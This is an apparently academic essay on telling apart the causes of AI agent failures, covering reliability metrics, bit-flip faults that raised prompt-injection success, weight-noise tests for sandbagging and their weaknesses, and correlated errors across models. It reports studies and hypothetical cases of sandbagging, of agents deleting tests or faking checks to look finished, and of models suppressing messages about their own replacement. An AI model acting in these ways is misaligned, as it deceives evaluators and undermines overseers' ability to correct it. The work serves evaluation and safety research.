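Both averages cover every pair of runs of the same task. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two runs use the same types of action in the same proportions and 1 when they have no type in common. The number of edits is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. For example, a coding agent might read a file, edit it and run a test in one run, then test first, read and edit in the next. Both runs use the same types of action in the same proportions, so the first score is 1. Moving the test takes one deletion and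 one insertion in a sequence of three, so the second score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

The robustness scores compare accuracy with and without a change:

R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

Tool faults, changes to the environment and paraphrases each have a separate robustness score. An agent that succeeds on 60 percent of the original tasks and 45 percent of the paraphrased ones has a prompt robustness of 0.75 (45/60).

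Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcome consistency was uniformly low, so agents that could solve a task often failed on another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, yet many did worse when the request was merely reworded, which Rabanser and colleagues find counterintuitive. Part of the drop may come from paraphrases that subtly changed the task, which would make a sound agent look fragile.

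Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. If so, some inconsistency comes from greater ability, and an evaluator should not take it as a sign of confusion.

### Why a reliability score does not reveal a goal

Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeded, so it discards the information an evaluator needs to look for an unintended target. An agent that fails every run scores 1 whether it deletes the backups each time, can never open the folder, or fails in five different ways. Error incoherence has the same limitation when calculated from passes and failures alone.

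Trajectory consistency is based on the agent's actions, but it can suggest the wrong conclusion. An agent that reaches the same wrong outcome by a different route each time will score low, even though this flexibility is some of the best evidence that it is pursuing a goal. The measure will also give a high score to an agent stuck repeating one useless command.

The robustness ratio compares totals, so an agent that solves one half of the tasks in their original wording and the other half after rewording gets a perfect score. The ratio is undefined for an agent that never succeeds on the original tasks. It also cannot exceed 1, so it cannot show when a disturbance improves the model's performance, which some researchers look for as a sign of deliberate underperformance.

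Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics to measure reliability, not alignment, so none of this is a fault in them. They warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

Their procedure would be more useful for diagnosis if the evaluator also recorded what each failed run brought about, such as which files the agent deleted or whom it emailed. The evaluator could calculate the chance that two failed runs ended in the same state, much as Althoubi did for wrong answers, and test whether rewording or tool faults lower it. If the chance was high, the evaluator would still need to check for simpler explanations, such as a task with only one easy way to fail.

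### Flipping bits in the weights

In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour in real agents comparable to that of the hypothetical delivery robot that drives to the wrong house because of a flipped bit. To imitate a random hardware failure, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen model weight for each faulted run. They flipped two because the error correction in modern AI chips can repair a single flipped bit. The weight stayed corrupted for the whole run, while the tools and environment worked normally.

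The researchers ran 218 tasks a total of 6,814 times, with a fault in more than 4,300 runs and no fault in more than 2,400. The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model controls smart home devices. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Agentic Misalignment places a model in scenarios where it could choose a harmful action. Most of the detailed results are for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model.

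Some of the faults caused obvious breakdowns, such as "token storms", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. These happened in 1.3 to 11.3 percent of the faulted AgentDojo runs, depending on the model. No agent recovered from one, because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action.

The other common breakdown was a malformed tool call, a command the tool cannot accept. The agents did get another chance after this error, and between 3.3 and 25.9 percent of affected runs still completed the user's task correctly. Some agents noticed that their intended change had not happened, while others checked their call against the tool's required format and corrected it. The rate of malformed calls was 61.4 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, 11.0 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 2.3 percent for IBM's Granite4.1-30B. Without the rates for runs with no flipped bits,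 it is unclear how many of these errors the flipped bits caused.

Under other faults, the model still wrote coherent text and made valid tool calls, but its actions were wrong. In one example it misinterpreted a number, in another it updated a transaction without justification, and in a third it escalated a problem to the wrong place. Software that checks whether a command is well formed would accept all three. An evaluator reading the transcript would probably suspect a misunderstanding, or even a motive, long before a memory fault. Rubey and colleagues give these examples but leave the question of how common such errors are to future work.

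The average effect on security and harmful behaviour was small or inconsistent:

| Model | Successful prompt injections, clean → faulted | Harmful actions, clean → faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.7% → 32.5% | 33.3% → 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.6% → 3.0% | 5.6% → 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 51.3% → 49.7% | 5.6% → 4.5% |

The injection figures come from AgentDojo and cover only pairs of runs in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault. In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, one model took harmful actions more often with bit flips, and the other two did so slightly less often. This is weak evidence that bit flips make models more harmful in general, and Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs.

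However, an average over thousands of faults can hide a single bad one. The researchers took one fault that had caused a successful prompt injection and replayed it in Qwen3.6-27B on all the AgentDojo tasks. The attack success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, while the share of user tasks that the agent completed went from 56 to 58 percent. On the Slack tasks, the attack success rate rose from 57 to 92 percent.

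The researchers picked this fault because it had already done damage, so the result shows that such faults exist but not that they are common. It is still a counterexample to the idea that random causes produce only random behaviour. While the corrupted weight stays in memory, that copy of the model will keep doing its ordinary work well and keep carrying out attackers' instructions more often than it should. The goals came from the attackers rather than the flipped bits. But an evaluator who tested only this copy could easily blame the model's training, as an observer of the delivery robot might.

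The evaluator can easily test the hardware explanation by loading a fresh copy of the weights on another machine and repeating the same prompts enough times to account for random variation in sampling. If the higher rate of successful attacks disappears, the problem was in the stored copy or the machine. If it remains, retraining the model or changing how people use it is more likely to help than new hardware.

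### Adding noise to expose deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance to hide a dangerous ability. The model is competently achieving an unintended goal, a low score, even though the result looks like a capability failure.

Tice and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding random noise to a model's weights to tell whether it is doing its best or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Noise should lower the score of a model that is doing its best. In a sandbagging model, it may first disrupt whatever is holding the score down, so the score rises. They added increasing amounts of noise to various models and tracked their scores on multiple-choice tests. The noise could raise the scores of models they had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag,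 and they called this effect a reliable signal across models.

The test uses an improvement ratio:

ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

A model that gets 40 percent of answers right normally and 60 percent at its best noise level has a ratio of 1.5. Because the formula uses the best result from several noise levels, chance alone will often raise the ratio a little above 1, especially on a short test. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging unless it is compared with the ratios of models known not to be sandbagging.

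Later tests found that noise misses many sandbagging models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used eleven password-locked models, which they had trained to answer school science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password. The gap between a model's accuracy with and without the password shows how much ability it is hiding. Noise recovered between 0 and 3 percent of that gap, whereas fine-tuning recovered between 90 and 103 percent. (Values above 100 mean that the model did better than it had with the password.)

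Le and colleagues also took one of the models and gradually moved a particular internal signal from its locked value towards its unlocked one. Accuracy stayed low until the signal was about 60 percent of the way there, then jumped. This may explain the poor result, because random noise spreads its effect over every weight and so would seldom push one signal that far without also damaging the model.

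In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a variant of the method on two password-locked models with 70 billion parameters. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread within either group, so a single ratio is weak evidence about a single model. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method is unreliable and does not distinguish sandbagging from benign underperformance, where a model does poorly because nobody has found the right way to bring out its abilities.

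The effect was much stronger in models that were only prompted to sandbag, where noise typically about doubled the score. Perhaps noise makes a model worse at following instructions, including the instruction to do badly. If so, the test works best on sandbagging that an evaluator could find anyway by reading the prompt.

### Why noise can also improve an honest model

The test assumes that noise rarely helps a model that is already trying to do well. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that this is often false. They made a thousand random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured

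δ(m) = probability that a random change raises the score by at least m

This probability increased with model size. On some tasks, most of the random changes were improvements. The problem of false alarms may therefore get worse as models grow.

Gan and Isola considered whether their models might have been sandbagging. They argue against it mainly by pointing to OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and methods are public, so anyone can check that its developers did not train it to underperform on purpose. Its scores also rose substantially when the researchers generated noisy copies of it, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and had them vote on each answer.

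Some of these gains came from fixing formatting errors, which lower a model's score but are unlikely to be deliberate. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points of one Qwen model's improved score came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in a format that the grading software rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems that the original model had answered incorrectly.

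Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, created variants of a model by adjusting only its output, without changing the weights. For each variant, they gave every token in the vocabulary a small random bonus or penalty, which stayed the same for all questions. They then kept the 50 best variants and combined their answers by vote, as Gan and Isola had done. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of an OLMo model from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent when noise was added to the weights.

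Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection of the best variants, and voting. The sandbagging test does not use voting, but it does select the best noise level, and that selection may account for part of any rise in the score. A rise too large to be luck can show that the model was capable of more than it first delivered, but not that the noise broke a mechanism for holding back.

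*Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests using fuzzing, or adding noise inside a model, to train sandbagging away. The post acknowledges that a fuzzed model usually produces incorrect information and only occasionally reveals a secret. But on tasks where performance is easy to measure, a developer could select the few noisy runs that went well and train the model on them, without first establishing why the others went badly.

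## Common-cause analysis of repeated failures

A failure that persists under every perturbation, or that appears in several models at once, probably has a cause that the runs or the models share. That cause could be an unintended target, a fact that none of the models learned, or a mistake in the answer key. Safety engineers have worked on a version of this problem since the 1970s. They call it common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail. They use duplicate equipment to protect people, but a duplicate is useless if whatever breaks one part also breaks the other.

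### Why parts fail, and why they fail together

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split the shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the most basic reason a part fails. The coupling factor is whatever the parts have in common that exposes them all to that cause. For example, sand from an oil well can wear out a valve. If two similar valves are in the same stretch of pipe, the sand may wear out both at about the same time.

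Engineers can remove the root cause with a sand filter, or weaken the coupling by moving one of the parts elsewhere or using two different kinds of equipment. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) warn in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that technicians who look after more kinds of device know each of them less well and may make more mistakes.

Hauge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, also describe a fire during which several shutdown valves at one facility closed too slowly. All of them drew hydraulic power from a single unit that a crew had recently overhauled. Air left in the lines had probably slowed the valves, which had no common weakness of their own, although their failing together suggested one. An evaluator who sees several agents fail in the same way has a similar reason to check their shared tools and servers before blaming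 the models.

### The beta factor

The most widely used measure of this problem is the beta factor (β), the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its redundant partners. If a component fails at a rate of λ per hour, it fails alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ and together with its partners at βλ.

Suppose two gas detectors watch the same room, and either can raise the alarm. Engineers test both every τ hours, and nobody would notice a failure between tests. Let λτ be 0.02, so each detector has about a 2 percent chance of failing before the next test. At a time t after the last test, the chance that a given detector has failed is about λt, which averages λτ/2, or 0.01, over the whole interval. For two independent detectors, the chance that both have failed is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3, or about 0.00013. With a beta factor of 0.1, the average chance that a gas leak finds both detectors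 out of action is

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2 = 0.018²/3 + 0.1 × 0.02/2 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.001

Shared causes produce one failure in ten but account for about 90 percent of the risk. Adding the second detector makes the system about nine times safer, whereas it would make it 75 times safer if all failures were independent. A third detector would reduce the independent part of the risk to about one in a million but leave the shared part at 0.001, because the model assumes that a common cause always disables every detector. In practice, a common cause sometimes leaves one detector working. The Norwegian PDS method, which Rausand and Lundteigen also describe, allows for this by halving the shared part of the risk when there are three detectors.

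### Checklists and field data

Few companies have seen enough common-cause failures to calculate beta from their own records. Part 6 of IEC 61508 therefore provides a checklist of 37 questions on matters such as the distance between parts, whether they use different technology, and staff training. Each "yes" adds to a score, and a table converts the total into beta. Beta ranges from 0.5 to 5 percent for the decision logic, and from 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for the valves and other devices that carry out the decisions. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the standard does not explain its scores, and that a single improvement usually leaves beta unchanged.

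Hauge and colleagues compared such assumptions with experience. They and plant staff reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and counted the dangerous failures that automatic checks had missed. The table compares some of their results with the values from the 2013 edition of a Norwegian data handbook.

| Equipment | Dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | New beta | 2013 handbook |
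|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

All the new values are above 10 percent, the maximum the IEC checklist can give for such equipment. SINTEF's next handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated its beta factors based on this study.

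The new values are less exact than they look. The level transmitters, which measure how full a vessel is, had 54 dangerous failures. Of these, 41 occurred alone and 13 came from three events that affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives a beta factor of 24 percent, counting each event as a single pair gives 13 percent, and a third method gives 18 percent. None of these figures is clearly right, because the records often did not show which transmitters were meant to back each other up.

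Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards an Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, argues nearly the opposite, that the checklist often overestimates beta and so leads to unnecessary safety measures. The SINTEF counts are stronger evidence for oil and gas equipment, but they may not hold for railways. Govardhan Rao also analysed railway safety data and found that most common causes arose in operation, whereas the checklist concentrates on design.

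### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have tried to make failures less likely to share a cause by using N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from one set of requirements, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a pair of such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

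Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

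Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But several programs failed together far more often than independence would predict, and on some inputs eight of them failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, though only for this problem. Most of the programmers had just a few months of work experience, so professional teams might have done better. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts had given them the most trouble.

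Cost used to be another objection to N-version programming. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents in place of students and finds that they can write enough versions cheaply. That makes it more important to know whether the versions are independent.

### Why independent work fails on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in 1985 how programs can fail together when their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs, this becomes

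P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the squared mean failure probability, the value expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 1 percent of inputs are so tricky that half of all programs get them wrong, and that no program fails on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they do so on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as often. The two programs need not contain the same bug or give the same wrong answer.

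The gas detectors follow the same formula, with the time since the last test in place of the input. The squared mean is (λτ)²/4 and the variance is (λτ)²/12, which add up to the (λτ)²/3 used above. Even detectors without a common cause are more likely to be out of service at the same time late in the interval, because each has had longer to fail.

If the two teams use different methods, the covariance between the methods' difficulties across inputs replaces the variance. This covariance shrinks when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. That is the argument for using different methods, since keeping the teams apart doesn't by itself have this effect.

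### Runs of one model

Runs of a single model share the same weights, and usually the same prompt, tools and grader. If the software draws a new random sample for each run, the runs are independent for a given prompt, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies directly, with θ(x) as the model's failure rate on prompt x.

Two models can therefore have the same overall failure rate but different chances of failing again after a failure on the same prompt. Suppose one model always fails on 2 percent of prompts and never on the others, while a second fails in 2 percent of runs on every prompt. After a failure, a rerun of the same prompt is certain to fail with the first model and has a 2 percent chance of failing with the second. In general this chance is E[θ²]/E[θ], where θ is a prompt's failure probability, and it is the closest thing a single model has to a beta factor. An evaluator can estimate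 it by running every prompt twice. A high value means that failures depend heavily on the prompt. This could be because the model pursues a target in certain situations, or because it lacks a skill, such as long division, that some prompts require.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies have different weights, but their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60 percent for 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. With the other measured factors held equal, coming from the same company raised agreement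 by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller, so most of the agreement does not depend on the models sharing a company.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they differed in company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

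similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would be expected to agree. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. By chance they would both be right on 64 percent and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3 percent, so chance agreement is 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.28.

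Both studies assume that unrelated models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are far more tempting than others, and people who had never met would also agree on those. Faulty answer keys could also account for part of the trend with accuracy. If 1 percent of a test's keys are wrong, they cause about one in thirty of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70 percent, but one in five for a model that scores 95 percent, and good models will give the same answer to those questions and be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues checked whether hard questions explain the trend and found only slightly more similarity on them.

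Later work has measured how much protection a group of models provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators to measure difficulty and found that it explained only 7 to 14 percent of the panel's shortfall. That suggests the models have something in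 common beyond finding the same items hard, although an item can be hard for models without being hard for people.

Pairwise correlations are also a poor guide to how often a whole group fails. Suppose three models answer four questions. The first is wrong on questions 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 2 and 3. Each pair shares one error, but all three never fail on the same question. If the third model is wrong on 1 and 4 instead, each pair still shares one error, but all three now fail on question 1. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, so a few wrong answer keys would change it noticeably.

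Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired 15 open models and measured how often both accepted the same false claim. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ on false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two models with positively correlated errors accept the same false claims more often than they would if their errors were independent. If each accepts 20 percent of false claims, both would accept 4 percent of them with independent errors, 8.2 percent with a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8 percent with a correlation of 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them when they used one type of probe to read the models' judgements from internal activity.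 The measured rates of joint acceptance were closer together, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent between them. With another type of probe, the rate was slightly higher between families than within them. The models' individual error rates affected joint acceptance at least as much as whether they belonged to the same family.

### What a cluster of failures can mean

Correlation shows that failures have something in common, but it does not identify the cause. The Research Triangle Institute had used the missile problem before Knight and Leveson and found two causes unrelated to the programmers' skill. The written requirements were ambiguous, and rounding differences made some programs look wrong when they had computed essentially the same result as the others. Knight and Leveson rewrote the requirements and gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Without those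 changes, their programs might have appeared to fail together even more often.

Faulty graders are just as much of a problem with language models. Chen's first grading program picked out the first letter it found in each response, so it misjudged models that wrote at length. Correcting the grader changed the measured accuracy of one such model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 26 percentage points. An evaluator can test for a faulty grader by reading a sample of the failures or by checking whether the "wrong" answers match what an expert would say.

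A language-model grader can also hide a cluster, because it will approve errors it shares. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers from other models. It passed 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51 percent to 41 percent.

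An ambiguous prompt tends to produce answers that fall into a few groups, each of which makes sense under one reading. If a user asks an agent to "clear out the old reports", some runs may delete last year's files, while others may delete every report except the newest. The failures should largely disappear once the user says which files to remove.

When models fail from shared ignorance, it helps to check whether they give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers to a hard calculation are scattered, they probably lack the ability and have no particular mistake in common. If they all give the same wrong number, a shared misconception or a standard shortcut is more likely. On the items that every judge in Kohli's panel got wrong, about half of the errors were incorrect verdicts of "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5 percent of items. The number of independent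 votes stayed low when Kohli reworded the prompt, which makes a single unlucky phrase a less likely cause. The models may all have learned too broad an idea of contradiction.

Gorbett and colleagues also used a check that needs no answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they may share little more than a tendency to say yes. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, a shared false belief is more plausible, though the models could also be giving an answer they were trained to prefer.

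Checking whether failures look alike is a poor test for an unintended objective, because pursuing one outcome may require different actions in different tasks. Suppose a coding agent aims to make its work look finished. It might delete a failing test in one project, write the expected output directly into the program in another, and report a check that it never ran in a third. These failures look unrelated, but the evaluator can find the connection by comparing what they achieve.

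The table sets out what each cause would lead an evaluator to expect. These are tendencies, and one cluster may have several causes.

| Shared cause | Failures within a task | Failures across tasks | What should remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty grader or answer key | The "wrong" answers often agree with each other and with an expert | They occur wherever the same grading fault applies | Correcting the grader |
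| Ambiguous prompt | Answers fall into a few sensible readings | They follow the ambiguous wording | Stating the request clearly |
| Faulty shared tool | Errors follow from what the tool returned | They occur wherever the agent uses the tool | Repairing the tool |
| Lack of ability | Answers are often scattered | They occur on tasks that need the ability | Easier tasks or more help |
| Shared misconception | Answers usually agree | They occur where the mistaken idea matters | Supplying the correct fact |
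| Unintended target | Actions may differ but lead to the same outcome | The same outcome recurs in unrelated tasks | Changing what the model pursues |

A model's false belief about people can be hard to distinguish from an unintended objective. If a model wrongly believes that users never want to hear about problems, it will leave bad news out of its reports on every kind of task, just as it would if it were trying to hide its failures. Telling it that this user does want to hear about problems should help if the cause is the false belief, but may make no difference if the model is trying to hide its failures.

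What the failing systems have in common can also help identify the cause. When models from several companies fail on the same task in the same way, the grader, prompt and tools are the first things to check, because all the models used them. When only one company's models fail, and they do so on many different tasks, their training is a more likely cause. This reasoning is not conclusive, because companies that train in similar ways could give their models the same unintended objective.

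A large number of failures may provide little evidence. Kohli's formula for panels of judges also applies to repeated runs. Suppose an evaluator runs each of ten tasks 20 times, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5. Each set of 20 runs is then worth 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or 1.9 independent runs, so all 200 are worth about 19 for estimating how often the model fails across tasks of this kind. More runs of the same task would show how reliably the model fails on it, but the evaluator needs new tasks to find out whether the same outcome recurs elsewhere.

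## Changing one factor at a time to find what a model is pursuing

Suppose an agent tidying a folder deletes backups only when the disk is nearly full. It may be trying to free up space, or the low-disk warning may simply trigger a habit. An evaluator can test this by keeping the warning but putting the backups on a second drive, where deleting them would free no space on the full one. An agent trying to free up space should now leave the backups alone and look for something else to delete, while one acting from habit should still delete them.

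Whether deletion frees space is a strategic factor, a feature of the situation that should change the model's behaviour only if the model is pursuing some outcome. Changing a strategic factor, unlike a perturbation, alters what the model would gain by misbehaving. A model pursuing an outcome should respond to that change much more than to details with no bearing on the outcome, such as the date. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may still be pursuing the outcome but have failed to notice the second drive.

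### Twelve factors

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the largest study of this kind. It tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in 11 environments, each with an opportunity to act against people's intentions. In one, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the model. In another, a spam filter can dismiss an alert about an AI system that has copied itself out of the company. The paper calls such actions "unsanctioned" rather than "misaligned" because many of them had plausible explanations other than a difference in values.

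They varied 12 factors, six of them strategic:

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt gives the model a goal | Whether the prompt tells the model to avoid actions people would not want |
| Whether the model's goal conflicts with people's goals | Whether the prompt encourages independence or consultation |
| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | How the prompt tells the model to reason |
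| Whether people will review the model's actions | How much irrelevant material surrounds the task |
| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | The date |
| Whether people can see the model's reasoning | The name of the tag that encloses the reasoning |

For each run, software picked each factor's value at random, independently of the others. GPT-5 then judged whether the model had taken the unsanctioned action, which happened in about 21 percent of the 628,653 runs.

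Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that sorting the factors into strategic and non-strategic was a judgement call. The first strategic factor is the most doubtful. A model that puts business results first after its prompt tells it to may be pursuing those results, but it is also following an instruction, much as it would with a non-strategic factor.

### Odds ratios

The researchers estimated the effect of each factor with a logistic regression:

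P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting level for a particular model in a particular environment, and each c is how much the value of one factor F raises or lowers that level. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so under this formula the odds are e^(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)). Changing one factor therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed number, called the odds ratio.

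For example, a rate of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies those odds by 1.5, giving 1.5 to 4, or a rate of 27 percent. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate from 5 percent to about 10, from 33 to 50, or from 96 to 98. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer this scale to percentage points because a rise from 1 to 5 percent is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50 to 54.

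To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much better the regression fitted the data with the strategic factors alone (S), the non-strategic factors alone (N), and both together (B):

strategic share = (S − N + B) / 2B

If the improvements were 60, 50 and 100, the strategic share would be 0.55.

### What changed the models' behaviour

The strategic share was slightly over half on average and between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 models with enough data. This figure is less informative than it sounds because it may depend on which factors the researchers chose, as UK AISI's own summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, points out. If they had left out the date and added another kind of threat, the share could have changed without any change in the models.

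Giving the model a goal and creating a conflict with people's goals each had an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. Of the clear effects these two factors had in particular models and environments, 92 percent were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Instructions to avoid unwanted actions or to consult people also had large effects. The date and the name of the tag made almost no difference.

Whether the action would work had only a small effect, although this factor tests the principle most directly. In one version, a calendar entry showed that the user was due to meet the recipient of an email later that day, so failing to send the email would not have kept the information from the recipient. Järviniemi and colleagues take the result as some evidence that the models responded to the more prominent parts of the story rather than to consequences. They also checked whether efficacy mattered more when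 the model had a goal, as it should for an agent pursuing that goal, and found nothing significant. However, they had often conveyed efficacy through small details like the calendar entry, while goal conflicts took up several paragraphs, so the models may have overlooked those details.

The strategic share showed no clear trend with capability. Goal conflict was the only factor that seemed to matter more for more capable models, and much of that came from a single environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing an imminent purchase of computer chips. When there was a goal conflict, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models often asked the user for confirmation instead of sending the email, which they practically never did without a conflict. Asking counted as unsanctioned because time was short, though it may well be what a careful assistant should do when the stakes seem high.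 When the researchers left out this environment and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models, and the strategic share fell there too.

The Claude 4.5 models also often said that they were being tested, and newer models have since replaced all of those in the study. UK AISI concludes that earlier demonstrations of bad behaviour partly indicate genuine misalignment in those situations. The paper more cautiously says that the work provides no direct evidence on whether the models were scheming or misaligned. That caution seems right, because the models responded so little to whether their actions would work.

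### Scenarios tuned to misfire

The first versions of these environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers reworked them until some appeared. Most misalignment research involves similar reworking, which can lead to what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis.

Suppose researchers write a scenario in which a company threatens to replace a model, and the model behaves well. They revise the scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. This doesn't establish that the model was protecting itself. The researchers chose every other detail because it worked with the threat in place, so almost any change might have reduced the misbehaviour.

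Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose the researchers try 20 wordings, run each 20 times, and the model misbehaves 5 percent of the time whatever the wording. At least one wording will still produce three or more failures, an apparent rate of at least 15 percent, with a probability of 79 percent. If the researchers choose that wording and then remove the threat, the rate will probably fall back towards 5 percent even though the threat had no effect. They could detect this error by running the chosen wording again, but that would not correct for details they had fitted to the threat.

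Järviniemi and colleagues therefore tested each revision on random combinations of the factors and on randomly chosen models, and kept changes that raised the average rate. They also published their questions and analysis plan in advance. They included a goal conflict in 75 percent of runs and a threat of replacement in 50 percent, which biased their revisions towards those conditions. They consider this bias a minor limitation. The precautions make comparisons between factors fairer, but the environments were still designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates provide little evidence about ordinary use.

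### Making a shortcut useless

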